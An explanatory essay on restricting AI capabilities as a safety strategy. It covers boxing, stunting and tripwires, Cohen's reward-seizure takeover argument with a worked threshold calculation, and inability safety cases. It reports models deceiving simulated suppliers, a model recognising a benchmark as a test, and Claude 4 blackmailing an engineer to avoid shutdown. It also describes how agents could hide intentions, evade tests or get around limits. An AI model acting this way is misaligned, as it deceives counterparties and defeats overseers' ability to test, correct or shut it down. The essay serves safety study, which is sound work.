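# Capability restriction as a strategy for reducing risks from advanced AI systems

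## What it means to restrict an AI system's capabilities

Capability restriction means deliberately building an AI system without some ability that would make it dangerous, or with that ability limited. The ability might be planning far ahead, reasoning at length or in ways people cannot observe, or knowing about a particular subject, such as how to modify a virus or how developers test the system. Restriction leaves a system without some of the means to do harm, while alignment is the effort to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend, whatever it is able to do. An aligned system may therefore be able to do great harm but have no inclination to do it.

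Researchers disagree about how much capability restriction achieves. Some think that leaving out the right abilities makes a system safe enough to use. Others object that it only postpones the problem, because someone will eventually build the unrestricted version. Some people accept this objection but still think the delay is worthwhile.

### Bostrom's four methods

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more intelligent than people. John Danaher, who summarised the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains Bostrom's problem with the example of a house buyer who hires an agent. The buyer cannot see how many houses the agent visited, and the agent cares more about the fee than about the house. Developers of a very capable AI are in the buyer's position. Bostrom's two broad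 remedies are to limit what the AI can do, which he called capability control, or to shape its goals, which he called motivation selection.

*Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) reprints Bostrom's definitions of his four methods of capability control. One of these, boxing, confines the system so that it can affect the outside world only through an approved channel. The box may be physical, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, or informational, as when an AI receives typed questions and may answer only yes or no.

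Incentive methods leave an AI's abilities intact and arrange its environment so that cooperating serves its goals. In one version, the AI values only cryptographic tokens, which people hand out one at a time. The first token carries 99% of all the value the AI could ever get, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that cooperating keeps the risk of losing the next token below 1%, while any disloyal act raises it to 2% or more. The AI then has little reason to attempt a long scheme to collect extra tokens later, because almost all the remaining value is in the next token.

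Tripwires are tests for attempts to escape containment, abilities above a set level, or suspicious changes inside the AI system. If developers find any of these, they shut down the project.

Stunting is what people now mean by capability restriction. In Bostrom's words, "constraints are imposed on the cognitive capabilities of the system". Danaher's examples are slow hardware, less memory, and data from a single narrow field such as peptide chemistry. Bostrom saw a dilemma in how much to stunt an AI, since too much would leave developers with one more piece of dumb software and too little would let the system work around its limits. He doubted that narrow data would solve this, because a sufficiently intelligent system might infer a great deal from facts that look harmless. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, adds that stunting, boxing and tripwires seem only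 to stall a superintelligence.

Bostrom's two categories, capability control and motivation selection, partly overlap. Motivation selection includes what he called domesticity, which means giving the AI goals that are deliberately limited in scope. A system that cares only about this week behaves much like one that cannot plan beyond it. Some proposals combine the two categories on purpose. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes an intentionally weak enclosure. Any nearly dangerous ability lets the AI break out, and breaking out leads to a quick shutdown.

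### Restriction, containment and restraint

"Limiting AI" can also refer to measures that have little to do with restricting a system's capabilities. Suppose a company wants software to run its purchasing but worries that the software might break into a supplier's computers. If the developers build the system without any knowledge of hacking, they have restricted its capabilities. If they leave the knowledge in but run the system on a computer with no internet access, they have limited its surroundings. In a report on AI risk, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the offline computer as an example of "controlling circumstances", which he treats separately from "controlling capabilities". A law against training systems strong enough to hack would be a form of development restraint, which covers any slowing, capping or forbidding of stronger systems by a company, an agreement or a state.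 Carlsmith calls this "capability restraint" in his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, so the terms are easy to confuse.

The three measures fail in different ways. Keeping the system on an offline computer protects the supplier only until the system gets a connection, because it still has its hacking skill. A system without the skill lacks it wherever it runs, at least until someone puts it back, but a competitor's system may still have it. A law can bind everyone if states enforce it.

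### What the three abilities contribute

Suppose now that the company gives its purchasing system a whole year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a test of roughly this kind, in which an AI model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the model must manage inventory, place orders, set prices, negotiate with suppliers who may be adversarial, and handle late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each run starts with $500. The best model on the September 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of about $15,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

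The system first needs a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that it uses to predict what will happen. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes a world model from a policy, which selects actions. A policy is π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given history h and task g. A simple world model is p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ after action a. The purchasing system's world model yields predictions such as "an order placed today arrives in two weeks" or "a supplier we pay late will serve other customers first".

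The world model may include knowledge about the system itself. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is an AI, how developers train and test it, and what situation it is in. This knowledge can affect a system's decisions, such as how it buys stock. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled details from the published paper about it. The model assumed a supplier's bankruptcy was staged, placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth.

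A system's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when choosing an action. In Zhu's formulation, the system maximises the sum of its rewards over T steps, where T is the horizon. Say the company needs 1,000 parts a month. Its present supplier charges $10 each, and a new supplier charges $8, but testing the new parts costs $12,000 once. Switching saves $2,000 a month, so it breaks even after six months and leaves the company $12,000 better off after twelve. A system with a one-month horizon compares a $12,000 cost with a $2,000 saving and never switches, however good its world model is.

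A system that plans only one day ahead can still work on a task for a year, and some unrestricted systems already behave in roughly this way. *MerchantBench* tested language models on running an online shop, over 48 year-long runs. The best configuration ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average final net assets. Some of the agents gradually stopped acting, and some failed to respond to delayed feedback.

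Reasoning is the process of drawing new conclusions from known facts through intermediate steps. If a company uses 30 units a day, delivery takes 14 days, and the purchasing manager wants 100 units in reserve, the system should reorder when stock falls to 520. That figure isn't in its training data, so the system has to work it out. When a language model writes out such steps before answering, the text is called its chain of thought, and a person can check it. Hidden reasoning is computation that never appears as text a person could read. The answer may be 520 either way, but only written reasoning lets the manager see how the system reached it, or that the system also considered lying to the supplier.

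These abilities cannot be separated cleanly. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalise across multi-step, goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices alone. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can reach, the more accurate the model must be. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose their actions partly at random, although a randomised agent yields a less accurate model than a deterministic one. The paper gives an error of order 1/√n for an extracted model, where n is the depth of the goals, or how much planning they require. So developers cannot remove a purchasing system's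 model of its purchasing environment and still have it plan well for a year. The theorems concern only the environment in which the agent achieves its goals, so they leave open whether such a system needs to know anything about virology or about its own training.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

Much of the reasoning about which abilities to restrict comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which sets out a six-premise argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. The argument starts from systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models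 of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Existing programs can have one of these properties without another. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game board. A text predictor that completes the sentence "the following is an excellent business plan" has produced a plan, but it does not plan in Carlsmith's sense unless it chose its words to further some objective. A strategically aware planner could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

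Restriction is appealing in theory because Carlsmith's argument needs all three properties together, so removing any one of them should block it. The restrictions under discussion affect some of these properties more than others.

| What developers leave out or cap | Condition it weakens | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in a powerful field, such as hacking | Advanced capability | Planning and strategic awareness |
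| Planning horizon | Agentic planning, in part | Plans that pay off quickly |
| Amount of reasoning | Agentic planning and advanced capability | Whatever the system can do without intermediate steps |
| Hidden reasoning | None directly, though people can read the plan | The ability to plan |
| Knowledge of people, institutions and the system's own situation | Strategic awareness | Skill and planning within the remaining field |

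Limits on a system's planning horizon are hard to classify as capability restrictions. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning has no minimum length, so a game program that plans a single move satisfies it. He discusses short-term goals as a way to control a system's objectives rather than its capabilities, and expects them to weaken the incentive to deceive, since a system with such goals gains less from deception that would help it only in the long run. His conditions also come in degrees, so a restriction may weaken one without removing it. Restricting a system to a narrow set of skills does not guarantee safety either. He thinks a system skilled at one kind of research, and not at hacking or persuasion, would be much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer, but a system whose only skill is breaking into computers and copying itself could still spread widely.

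### Removal, suppression and where to apply a limit

Developers can take an ability out of a system or keep the system from displaying it. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach removal and the second suppression. Under the paper's standard, nobody should be able to draw the ability out of the model in any context, whether through ordinary use or deliberate attack. The paper contrasts this with alignment, which depends on context, so attackers can defeat alignment by presenting a harmful request as an educational one.

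Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish three places to apply a limit, the earliest of which is the training data. Developers filter out documents, select a narrow collection or generate artificial text, so that the model never learns the unwanted knowledge or skill. Had Anthropic left the Vending-Bench paper out of Claude's training data, the model could not have recalled it during the test. Filtering is difficult because developers must find nearly every document that contributes to the ability, and a model may still piece together the missing knowledge from harmless facts. But filtering aims to actually remove the ability, and Siddiqui and colleagues consider it the most robust defence for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

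Developers can also restrict capabilities through the training method. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Both techniques mostly suppress an ability without removing it, and further training or a clever prompt can bring it back. Unlearning tries to remove the ability by erasing the influence of chosen examples after the model has learned from them, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which traces remained and the knowledge re-emerged.

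Finally, developers can restrict the deployed system by screening its inputs and outputs, monitoring its chain of thought, or blocking certain tools. These measures are suppression because they leave the model unchanged. They are also close to boxing, because a filter is part of the product but sits outside the model. Some of these controls can provide guarantees that training cannot, such as that a purchasing system never accesses the bank account without approval. Users of an open-weight model, however, can remove these controls.

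Much useful knowledge is dual-use, which complicates any attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from an AI system. For example, the same knowledge of virology can help someone make a pathogen or a vaccine.

### Misuse and loss of control

How much a given limit helps depends on who or what would cause the harm. Misuse means that a person uses the system to do damage. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of loss of control in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour.

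Someone who misuses a model already has a goal, and often a plan and an understanding of power, but lacks the necessary skills. Leaving virology out of a model therefore hampers someone who wants to build a pathogen. Limiting the model to planning a week ahead hardly hampers them, because they can do the longer-term planning themselves.

A system can also choose harmful means itself. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy. They had been told only to make as much money as possible in a year. This is far from a system that nobody can steer, but no malicious user was involved, and filtering out virology would not have prevented the deception. Limits on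 planning, or on what the models know about deceiving people, at least address the relevant capabilities.

Some abilities matter on both counts. Uuk and colleagues name persuasion and autonomous replication, a model's ability to make and maintain copies of itself. They also distinguish capabilities, which make loss of control possible and are what restriction targets, from propensities, which determine whether a system would use those capabilities. The evidence that such capabilities exist is still modest. After grading 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", partly because the studies with positive results had no way to separate self-knowledge from memorised text. That distinction may matter less for restriction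 than for measurement, since Claude Fable 5.2's purchasing suffered even though it drew on memorised text to recognise its test.

Uuk and colleagues assess only active loss of control, in which a system works against human oversight. They leave aside passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until nobody understands those decisions well enough to intervene. Restricting strategic awareness would do little to prevent the passive kind, since managers may stop checking a purchasing system's orders even if it lacks strategic awareness and cannot deceive them.

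## The case for leaving dangerous capabilities out

Supporters of capability restriction argue that Carlsmith's three conditions must all hold for the danger to arise, so removing one should be enough to prevent it. They add that developers can show that a system lacks an ability more easily than they can show that it has good intentions. They also think that most of what people want from AI does not require the dangerous combination, so leaving part of it out would mean giving up fairly little.

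### Why a long-term planner gains by removing people

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the dangerous combination in detail. The article appeared in *Science*, and its authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It focuses on long-term planning agents, which are algorithms that produce plans and prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long time horizon. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers send a system a numerical reward and the system learns to choose actions that maximize it.

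Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. Suppose an agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does, and gathers information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Its reward arrives through some physical process, such as a program writing a number into memory. The agent can't rule out that interfering with this process would bring high reward, so if the drawbacks of experimenting are small, it will try. Once in control of the process, it would set its reward to the maximum. After that, it could do better only by making an interruption less likely, and people are an obvious source of interruptions. The risk of interruption never falls to zero, so the agent would always have a reason to put more energy into precautions. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

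How far ahead an agent counts reward matters because a takeover reduces its reward at first and increases it later. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point of reward a day and earns 0.8 by doing its job. Seizing the reward process would take 30 days, during which the agent would earn nothing. The attempt would have a 90% chance of success, after which the agent would earn the full point every day. If it failed, the agent would earn nothing. Over T days, the expected reward is 0.8T for doing the job and 0.9(T − 30) for attempting the takeover, so the takeover is the better choice only if T is above 270 days. An agent that counts only the next 30 days of reward would do its job, even if it knew exactly how to take over. But if the preparation took three days, the threshold would drop to 27 days and the same agent would attempt the takeover, so a short horizon protects only against plans that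 take a long time.

Cohen has proposed a deliberately short-sighted agent in a design he calls Boxed Myopic AI. The agent talks with a person in a sealed room and cares only about reward from the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It may understand how its words would affect the rest of the world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen concedes that the design would be inconvenient for some commercial uses.

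The argument applies only to agents that meet its assumptions. Cohen does not say that developers will build them, and in 2024 he described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came mainly from imitating human text. He also thinks that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even wonderful, but that nobody knows how to make one.

### Testing, and the proposed ban

If developers test whether an agent would escape by giving it a real opportunity, it may succeed, while a fake opportunity gives a meaningful result only if the agent is fooled. An agent that recognises the test, and knows that only agents that pass will be deployed, has an incentive to behave well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that such an agent would hide its intentions and gather power until it had a workable plan. In the meantime, it might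 earn its reward honestly to avoid suspicion.

Cohen expects that testing agents with fake opportunities to misbehave will work for a while. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers in which the method catches the most advanced agents of the day, but those results would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognised the opportunities as fake. Claude Fable 5.2 has already recognised one harmless benchmark, Vending-Bench 2, as a test.

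Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Regulators would list the capabilities that could let an agent escape control and estimate the resources and training needed to produce them. They would treat any long-term planner trained with at least that level of resources as dangerous, even if it had not yet shown those capabilities. Computing power is the obvious measure, though Cohen calls it crude and leaves the threshold uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

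He would exempt systems that only imitate people, because they would act about as competently as the people they imitate. But he acknowledges that imitating a person very accurately might take more intelligence than the person has, and that someone might retrain the imitator to use that intelligence for something else.

The ban is a form of development restraint, but it targets a particular combination of abilities. A company could comply by building a system that knows just as much but does not plan far ahead. Cohen accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless agents, since nobody can yet identify precisely which ones would escape. He would relax it as the science improves.

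### Limiting autonomous operation

A threshold based on training compute works badly if an agent does much of its planning after training, by searching through many possible plans each time it runs. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) raises this problem for rules such as the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators would struggle to cap computation at run time too, because agents can store results for later use, and several people can run copies of the same agent in parallel.

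Osogami instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement. An agent may take T consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk from any starting point. Developers would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how long it may run alone, how they measure that length, and what evidence they have that shorter runs are safe. The limit could count only actions that affect the outside world. For example, a purchasing system might be allowed a total of 20 emails, orders and payments before a manager must review its work, with no limit on the words it writes while reasoning.

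A cap on the number of actions a system can take without human approval is easy to check, because a regulator can count actions without understanding the model or the state of the world. But the cap doesn't limit how far ahead the system plans. A purchasing system could place an order whose real purpose is months away, then carry on after a manager approves it.

The step from T − 1 to T is also least reliable for the agents that worry Cohen. An agent that needs 50 actions to take over has a strong reason to behave well in runs of 49. Osogami does mention agents that act harmlessly until a set date, and offers the proposal as a baseline for further work. The proposal does not settle how to make sure that agents stop at the limit, or how to handle agents that end up working together by chance.

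### Arguing from inability

Tests of ability have an advantage over tests of intentions, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks, though it can hide one it has. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes one way to make hiding skills harder. Developers train the model on a random half of the tests, so that it learns to perform as well as it can, and then score it on the other half.

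The results can support a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One inability argument is that the model cannot scheme (covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend), and another is that it could not do serious harm even if it tried. Neither argument holds in the paper's worked example, because the model does well on most tests of openly written scheming, has a basic ability to disguise such reasoning, and does well on tests of sabotage such as corrupting training data.

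Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Let H be the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, S stealth at the level of the best humans, and A sufficient situational awareness. The case then has a simple form:

- H requires both S and A.
- The model lacks S or lacks A.
- Therefore the model lacks H.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion holds if its premises are true, and DeepMind doesn't have to show what Gemini's goals are. DeepMind supports the premise that causing harm requires certain capabilities with published research and its own threat analysis. Its evidence that Gemini lacks those capabilities is test results on stand-in tasks.

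*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found in about four person-months of work. They praise the safety case for its clarity but think DeepMind has not shown that causing severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers cite two accidents in response. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

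Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and nobody was scheming in either case. But the accidents show that one bad change can cause major damage if it reaches an important system and the ordinary checks fail. An AI with access to such a system might need very little stealth to cause similar damage.

A system without situational awareness can still do harm. A coding agent that doesn't know it is an AI could release a faulty update like CrowdStrike's. Such an accident would not refute a safety case about scheming, but a manager would be wrong to conclude from that case that the model was safe. Even for scheming, the reviewers found that the works DeepMind cites do not establish "basic" situational awareness as the right minimum. Those works show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

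Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks a capability also go out of date. Developers are trying to add situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth because these make products more useful. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They consider timing problems such as a model that becomes more capable while the safety claim is still in force, and code that has already shipped in the company's products.

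### How much people can get without the full combination

Restriction is much easier to defend if the dangerous combination of capabilities is rarely needed. Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes that combination as the overlap of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely competent at one task but does not act on its own. A self-driving car that drove better than any human would be autonomous and competent but not general, because it could only drive.

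Developers can limit each property in a different way. They can restrict which tools and computers an agent can reach, remove knowledge of whole fields, or use a less capable model when the task doesn't need a better one. Aguirre would allow most systems that lack one of the properties, but he argues in Keep the Future Human that nobody should build a system with high levels of all three until its developers can guarantee that it is secure. He believes people can have "(almost) everything humanity wants" without such systems.

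The engineer Eric Drexler had earlier proposed AI services as an alternative to a single general agent. Mateusz summarises the idea in *Bounded AI might be viable*, writing that a service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. One service might forecast how many parts a company needs, another compare suppliers' prices and a third draft the order. Each would stop when it finished, and none would have the goal of making the company richer over the next year. But somebody still has to combine the results, and if the company gives that job to an AI system too, the whole arrangement may become a long-term planner.

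*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that people and institutions have long-term objectives, such as keeping factories running, and will probably want AI systems that pursue them. Training on tasks with many steps may also produce such systems by default. The exceptions Aguirre allows for with "almost" could therefore include much of what businesses would pay for, even if they include little of what medicine or science needs.

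### Bounded AI

The Bounded AI proposal, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, would let systems act on their own but only within a chosen domain. It treats each capability as one dimension of a space. Mateusz conjectures that this space contains a zone where systems are strong enough to deliver much of the benefit people hope for from superintelligence, but not strong enough to cause a catastrophe. A system in this zone would have a spiky profile, with great skill at some things and little at others.

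Leaving dangerous capabilities out is most plausible for a system like a drug-discovery assistant, which reads the literature, chooses where to search for new drugs, and designs and runs experiments on cells or small lab-grown organs. This work requires biology, chemistry and competent use of research tools. The assistant must not have a good model of human psychology and social dynamics, which it could use to persuade people, or the computer engineering skills it would need to copy itself elsewhere. The two sets of abilities look separable, because knowing how a molecule binds to a protein is little help in persuading a technician to do something. Developers could train the assistant on data that leaves out politics and society.

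The assistant might still damage equipment or find a drug with disastrous side effects, so Mateusz wants a person or a conventional program to check every experiment before it runs, and wants thorough animal and human trials done later. The assistant also searches the internet, where it could read about the subjects its developers left out. The list of forbidden subjects is meant to prevent loss of control, so it would not stop someone from using the same chemistry to design a poison.

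Software engineering is much harder to fit into the zone. Here Mateusz would forbid the ability to deliberately introduce backdoors and vulnerabilities, to escape to another computer, and to improve itself. Suppose the agent reviews the login code for a hospital's website and notices that one page never asks for a password. To recognize the problem, it has to understand that an attacker could get in, so it also knows that deleting the password check from another page would let an attacker in there. Likewise, an agent that can install a program on a new server knows most of what it needs to install a copy of itself.

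Mateusz's safety measures for the software engineer are extensive tests, formal proofs about the code in high-risk uses, and a rule against the agent improving itself. These are sensible, but they do more to catch or prevent misbehavior than to limit what the agent is able to do. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when its beneficial capabilities are hard to separate from its harmful ones, and gives software for life-critical systems as one example. The proposal also rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, because people understand that domain too poorly to set the bounds.

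Restricting a model's capabilities and checking it from outside can support each other. Risk depends on what the whole system can do, including its tools and any monitoring, and monitoring works only if the model cannot get around it. A drug-discovery assistant that knows nothing about computer security is easier to monitor than an AI software engineer that may understand the monitor better than the people who installed it.

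### Red cars and blue cars

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that the useful abilities can be separated from the forbidden ones in the cases that matter. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of an AI that persuades the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would only talk, but to win over wary people who know its reputation, it would have to predict their possible reactions and steer towards an unlikely outcome. They argue that this takes thinking general enough to work on almost any other problem, including how to escape its operators' control. They compare this to training an AI to drive red cars, after which developers should not be surprised when it also drives blue ones.

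Mateusz offers evidence that an AI system can be useful without having every ability. AlphaFold is valuable and has no general skills to misuse. Even general models had uneven abilities in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly, and did worse than the older GPT-4o on some language tasks. Nobody planned those gaps, though, and Mateusz accepts that they may not last. AlphaFold is the better evidence, but its developers built it for a single task, so it does not show that one ability can be removed from a general model.

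Both sides may be right about their own examples. Proteins do not react to AlphaFold's predictions, but politicians do react to an AI that is trying to persuade them. The theorems about world models suggest the same division, since an agent needs an accurate model of its environment, which for a persuader is people.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that systems narrow enough to be safe tend to have too little impact. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the best human players in the 1990s without transforming the economy. People began to expect a transformation with ChatGPT, a far more general system. AlphaFold, a narrow tool that matters a great deal to biology, is a partial counterexample.

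But *If Anyone Builds It* sets a higher bar than usefulness by asking how a narrow system would stop other developers from building a dangerous one. An AI that only outputs mathematical proofs, which a trusted program then checks, might be quite safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no theorem whose proof would prevent someone else from building a superintelligence. A worldwide rule that allowed only proof-writing AI might prevent it, but the protection would then come from the rule rather than the proofs.

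## The case that restriction only postpones the problem

Yudkowsky and Soares object that building an AI that only writes proofs would not stop others from building something more dangerous. Other critics point out that a limited system may still have bad goals, that a capable system has reason to get around its limits, and that developers may have to study capable systems to learn how to make them safe.

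Each objection might show that restriction is useless, because it does not reduce the danger at all, or only that it is insufficient, because the danger falls but is still too high. Seat belts are insufficient, since people still die wearing them, but they prevent many deaths.

### The limit goes and the goals remain

Restricting an AI system's capabilities limits what it can do but doesn't change its goals. If those goals are bad, the danger returns when the restriction ends. Bostrom drew this conclusion in chapter 12 of *Superintelligence*. He called capability control at best "a temporary and auxiliary measure" and argued that unless people plan to confine a superintelligence forever, they will have to master motivation selection, which means giving it good values.

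He was blunter in remarks in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015). He said limits might help in the early stages, but he did not expect people to keep a superintelligence confined "forever, or even for a short time", partly because it might trick its gatekeepers into letting it out. The article's examples were an AI with no internet access and one with no robotic arms, which are limits on the system's surroundings. A system that understands too little about people to deceive them would find trickery harder, so his remark is a stronger objection to boxing than to stunting.

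Suppose the purchasing company's developers leave knowledge of hacking out of their system, and it behaves well for two years. The company then wants it to check suppliers' websites for security holes, so the developers add that knowledge. If the system's only goal is to get cheap parts, it may now break into a supplier's website and read its private price list. The two years of good behavior were no evidence against this, because the system didn't know how to hack then.

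*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. This had been enough while people used Claude mainly for conversation. But when researchers put Claude 4 in fictional scenarios where it could act, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this happened mainly because the safety training had not taught the model how to behave in such situations, rather than because some part of the training had encouraged it. Nobody had withheld tools as a safety measure, but adding them had much the same effect as lifting a capability restriction.

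Good behaviour from today's models is only modest reassurance about stronger ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) says he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

The objection also depends on two assumptions, that developers will eventually remove the limit and that nobody will have solved alignment by then. The first is doubtful for some products. The developers of a drug-discovery assistant, for example, may never have a reason to give it a good model of human psychology. The second depends on how people use the time. *Superintelligence 13* suggests that an AI under control might be almost as useful as one that shares its developers' goals, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation.

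Bostrom's description of restriction as "auxiliary" implies that it helps but is not sufficient. Restriction would be useless only if the time gained had no value, and it could even do harm if unused potential built up behind the limit and emerged all at once, an effect known as overhang.

### Someone else builds the unrestricted version

A developer can restrict only its own systems. If a rival can build the unrestricted version and expects to profit from it, the rival's system may do the harm that the careful developer avoided. The guide *Superintelligence 13* raises the worry that an unconstrained AI will overtake the controlled one as soon as somebody is less careful, which makes capability control much like slowing down AI research. In the discussion below the guide, a political scientist objected to how often the other participants wrote "we", because politics always includes a "them"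 and even a single country has several security agencies that compete and keep secrets from each other.

How much one developer can achieve alone depends on the kind of harm. If a company sells a purchasing system that cannot hack, that system will not break into any supplier's computers, which is a benefit whatever the company's rivals sell.

It takes only one developer to cause a global catastrophe. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If one developer restricts its system enough to eliminate its own risk, the total falls only to 37%. If nine do so, it falls to 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a limit reduces risk far more when nearly every developer adopts it than when only one does.

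A developer that only aligns its own system, even perfectly, also leaves nine others who might cause the catastrophe. But an aligned system does not have to be weak, so its developer could use it to defend against the others' systems or to stay ahead of them. Restriction gives up some of that strength, and how much depends on the defence needed. A drug-discovery assistant could speed up work on a treatment for an engineered virus without being able to persuade anyone, whereas defending computers against an AI that hacks probably takes a system that understands hacking.

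Rivals may also have no use for the ability a developer leaves out. Customers often prefer a constrained product. For example, a chatbot that reliably answers questions sells better than a raw language model that might continue a question with ten more. Nobody would pay extra for a purchasing system that plans a thousand years ahead. But planning a month ahead is worth more than planning a day ahead, and planning a year ahead is worth more still, so competition may push developers past the point where long-range planning becomes dangerous. The essayist Gwern Branwen expects similar pressure to turn AI tools that only give advice into agents that act.

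This objection comes closest to showing that restriction is useless, at least for a single company that worries about a global catastrophe and has a reckless rival close behind that it cannot stop. The objection is much weaker if the rival is years behind or if a law applies the same limit to both. It is therefore mainly an argument for combining restriction with development restraint, as Cohen and colleagues do when they propose a ban on certain planning agents.

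### A capable system works around its limits

The two objections so far assume that limits hold until people remove them, but a system might also remove its own. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents two theses that underlie this concern. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence alone does not make a system benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and improving their own abilities.

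Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, an article in an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, applies this reasoning to capability limits. It concerns AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning a system about as capable as people across most kinds of task. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers probably want the first AGIs not to improve themselves quickly, because a large jump in ability between training and use is one of the main reasons alignment might be hard.
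2. Improving itself would help an AGI with nearly any goal.
3. By default, then, an AGI would search for ways to defeat a simple block on self-improvement.
4. Developers who want to limit an AGI's capabilities therefore also need a way to remove its incentive to improve itself.

Suppose developers cap the purchasing system's reasoning at 1,000 words per order. A better delivery schedule would save $400, but working it out takes more than 1,000 words. The system can pay another AI $50 to do the extra reasoning, which gets around the cap without breaking it and saves a net $350. The developers could forbid that purchase too, but the system's goal would still give it a reason to use any other route they had overlooked.

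Arbital objects that with such a block, developers would rely on a safety measure that their own AI has an incentive to defeat. This violates what Arbital calls the nonadversarial principle, which is that developers should not build a system that works against them and then try to hold it back. The block also fails the Omni Test, which requires that a system would still be safe if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful.

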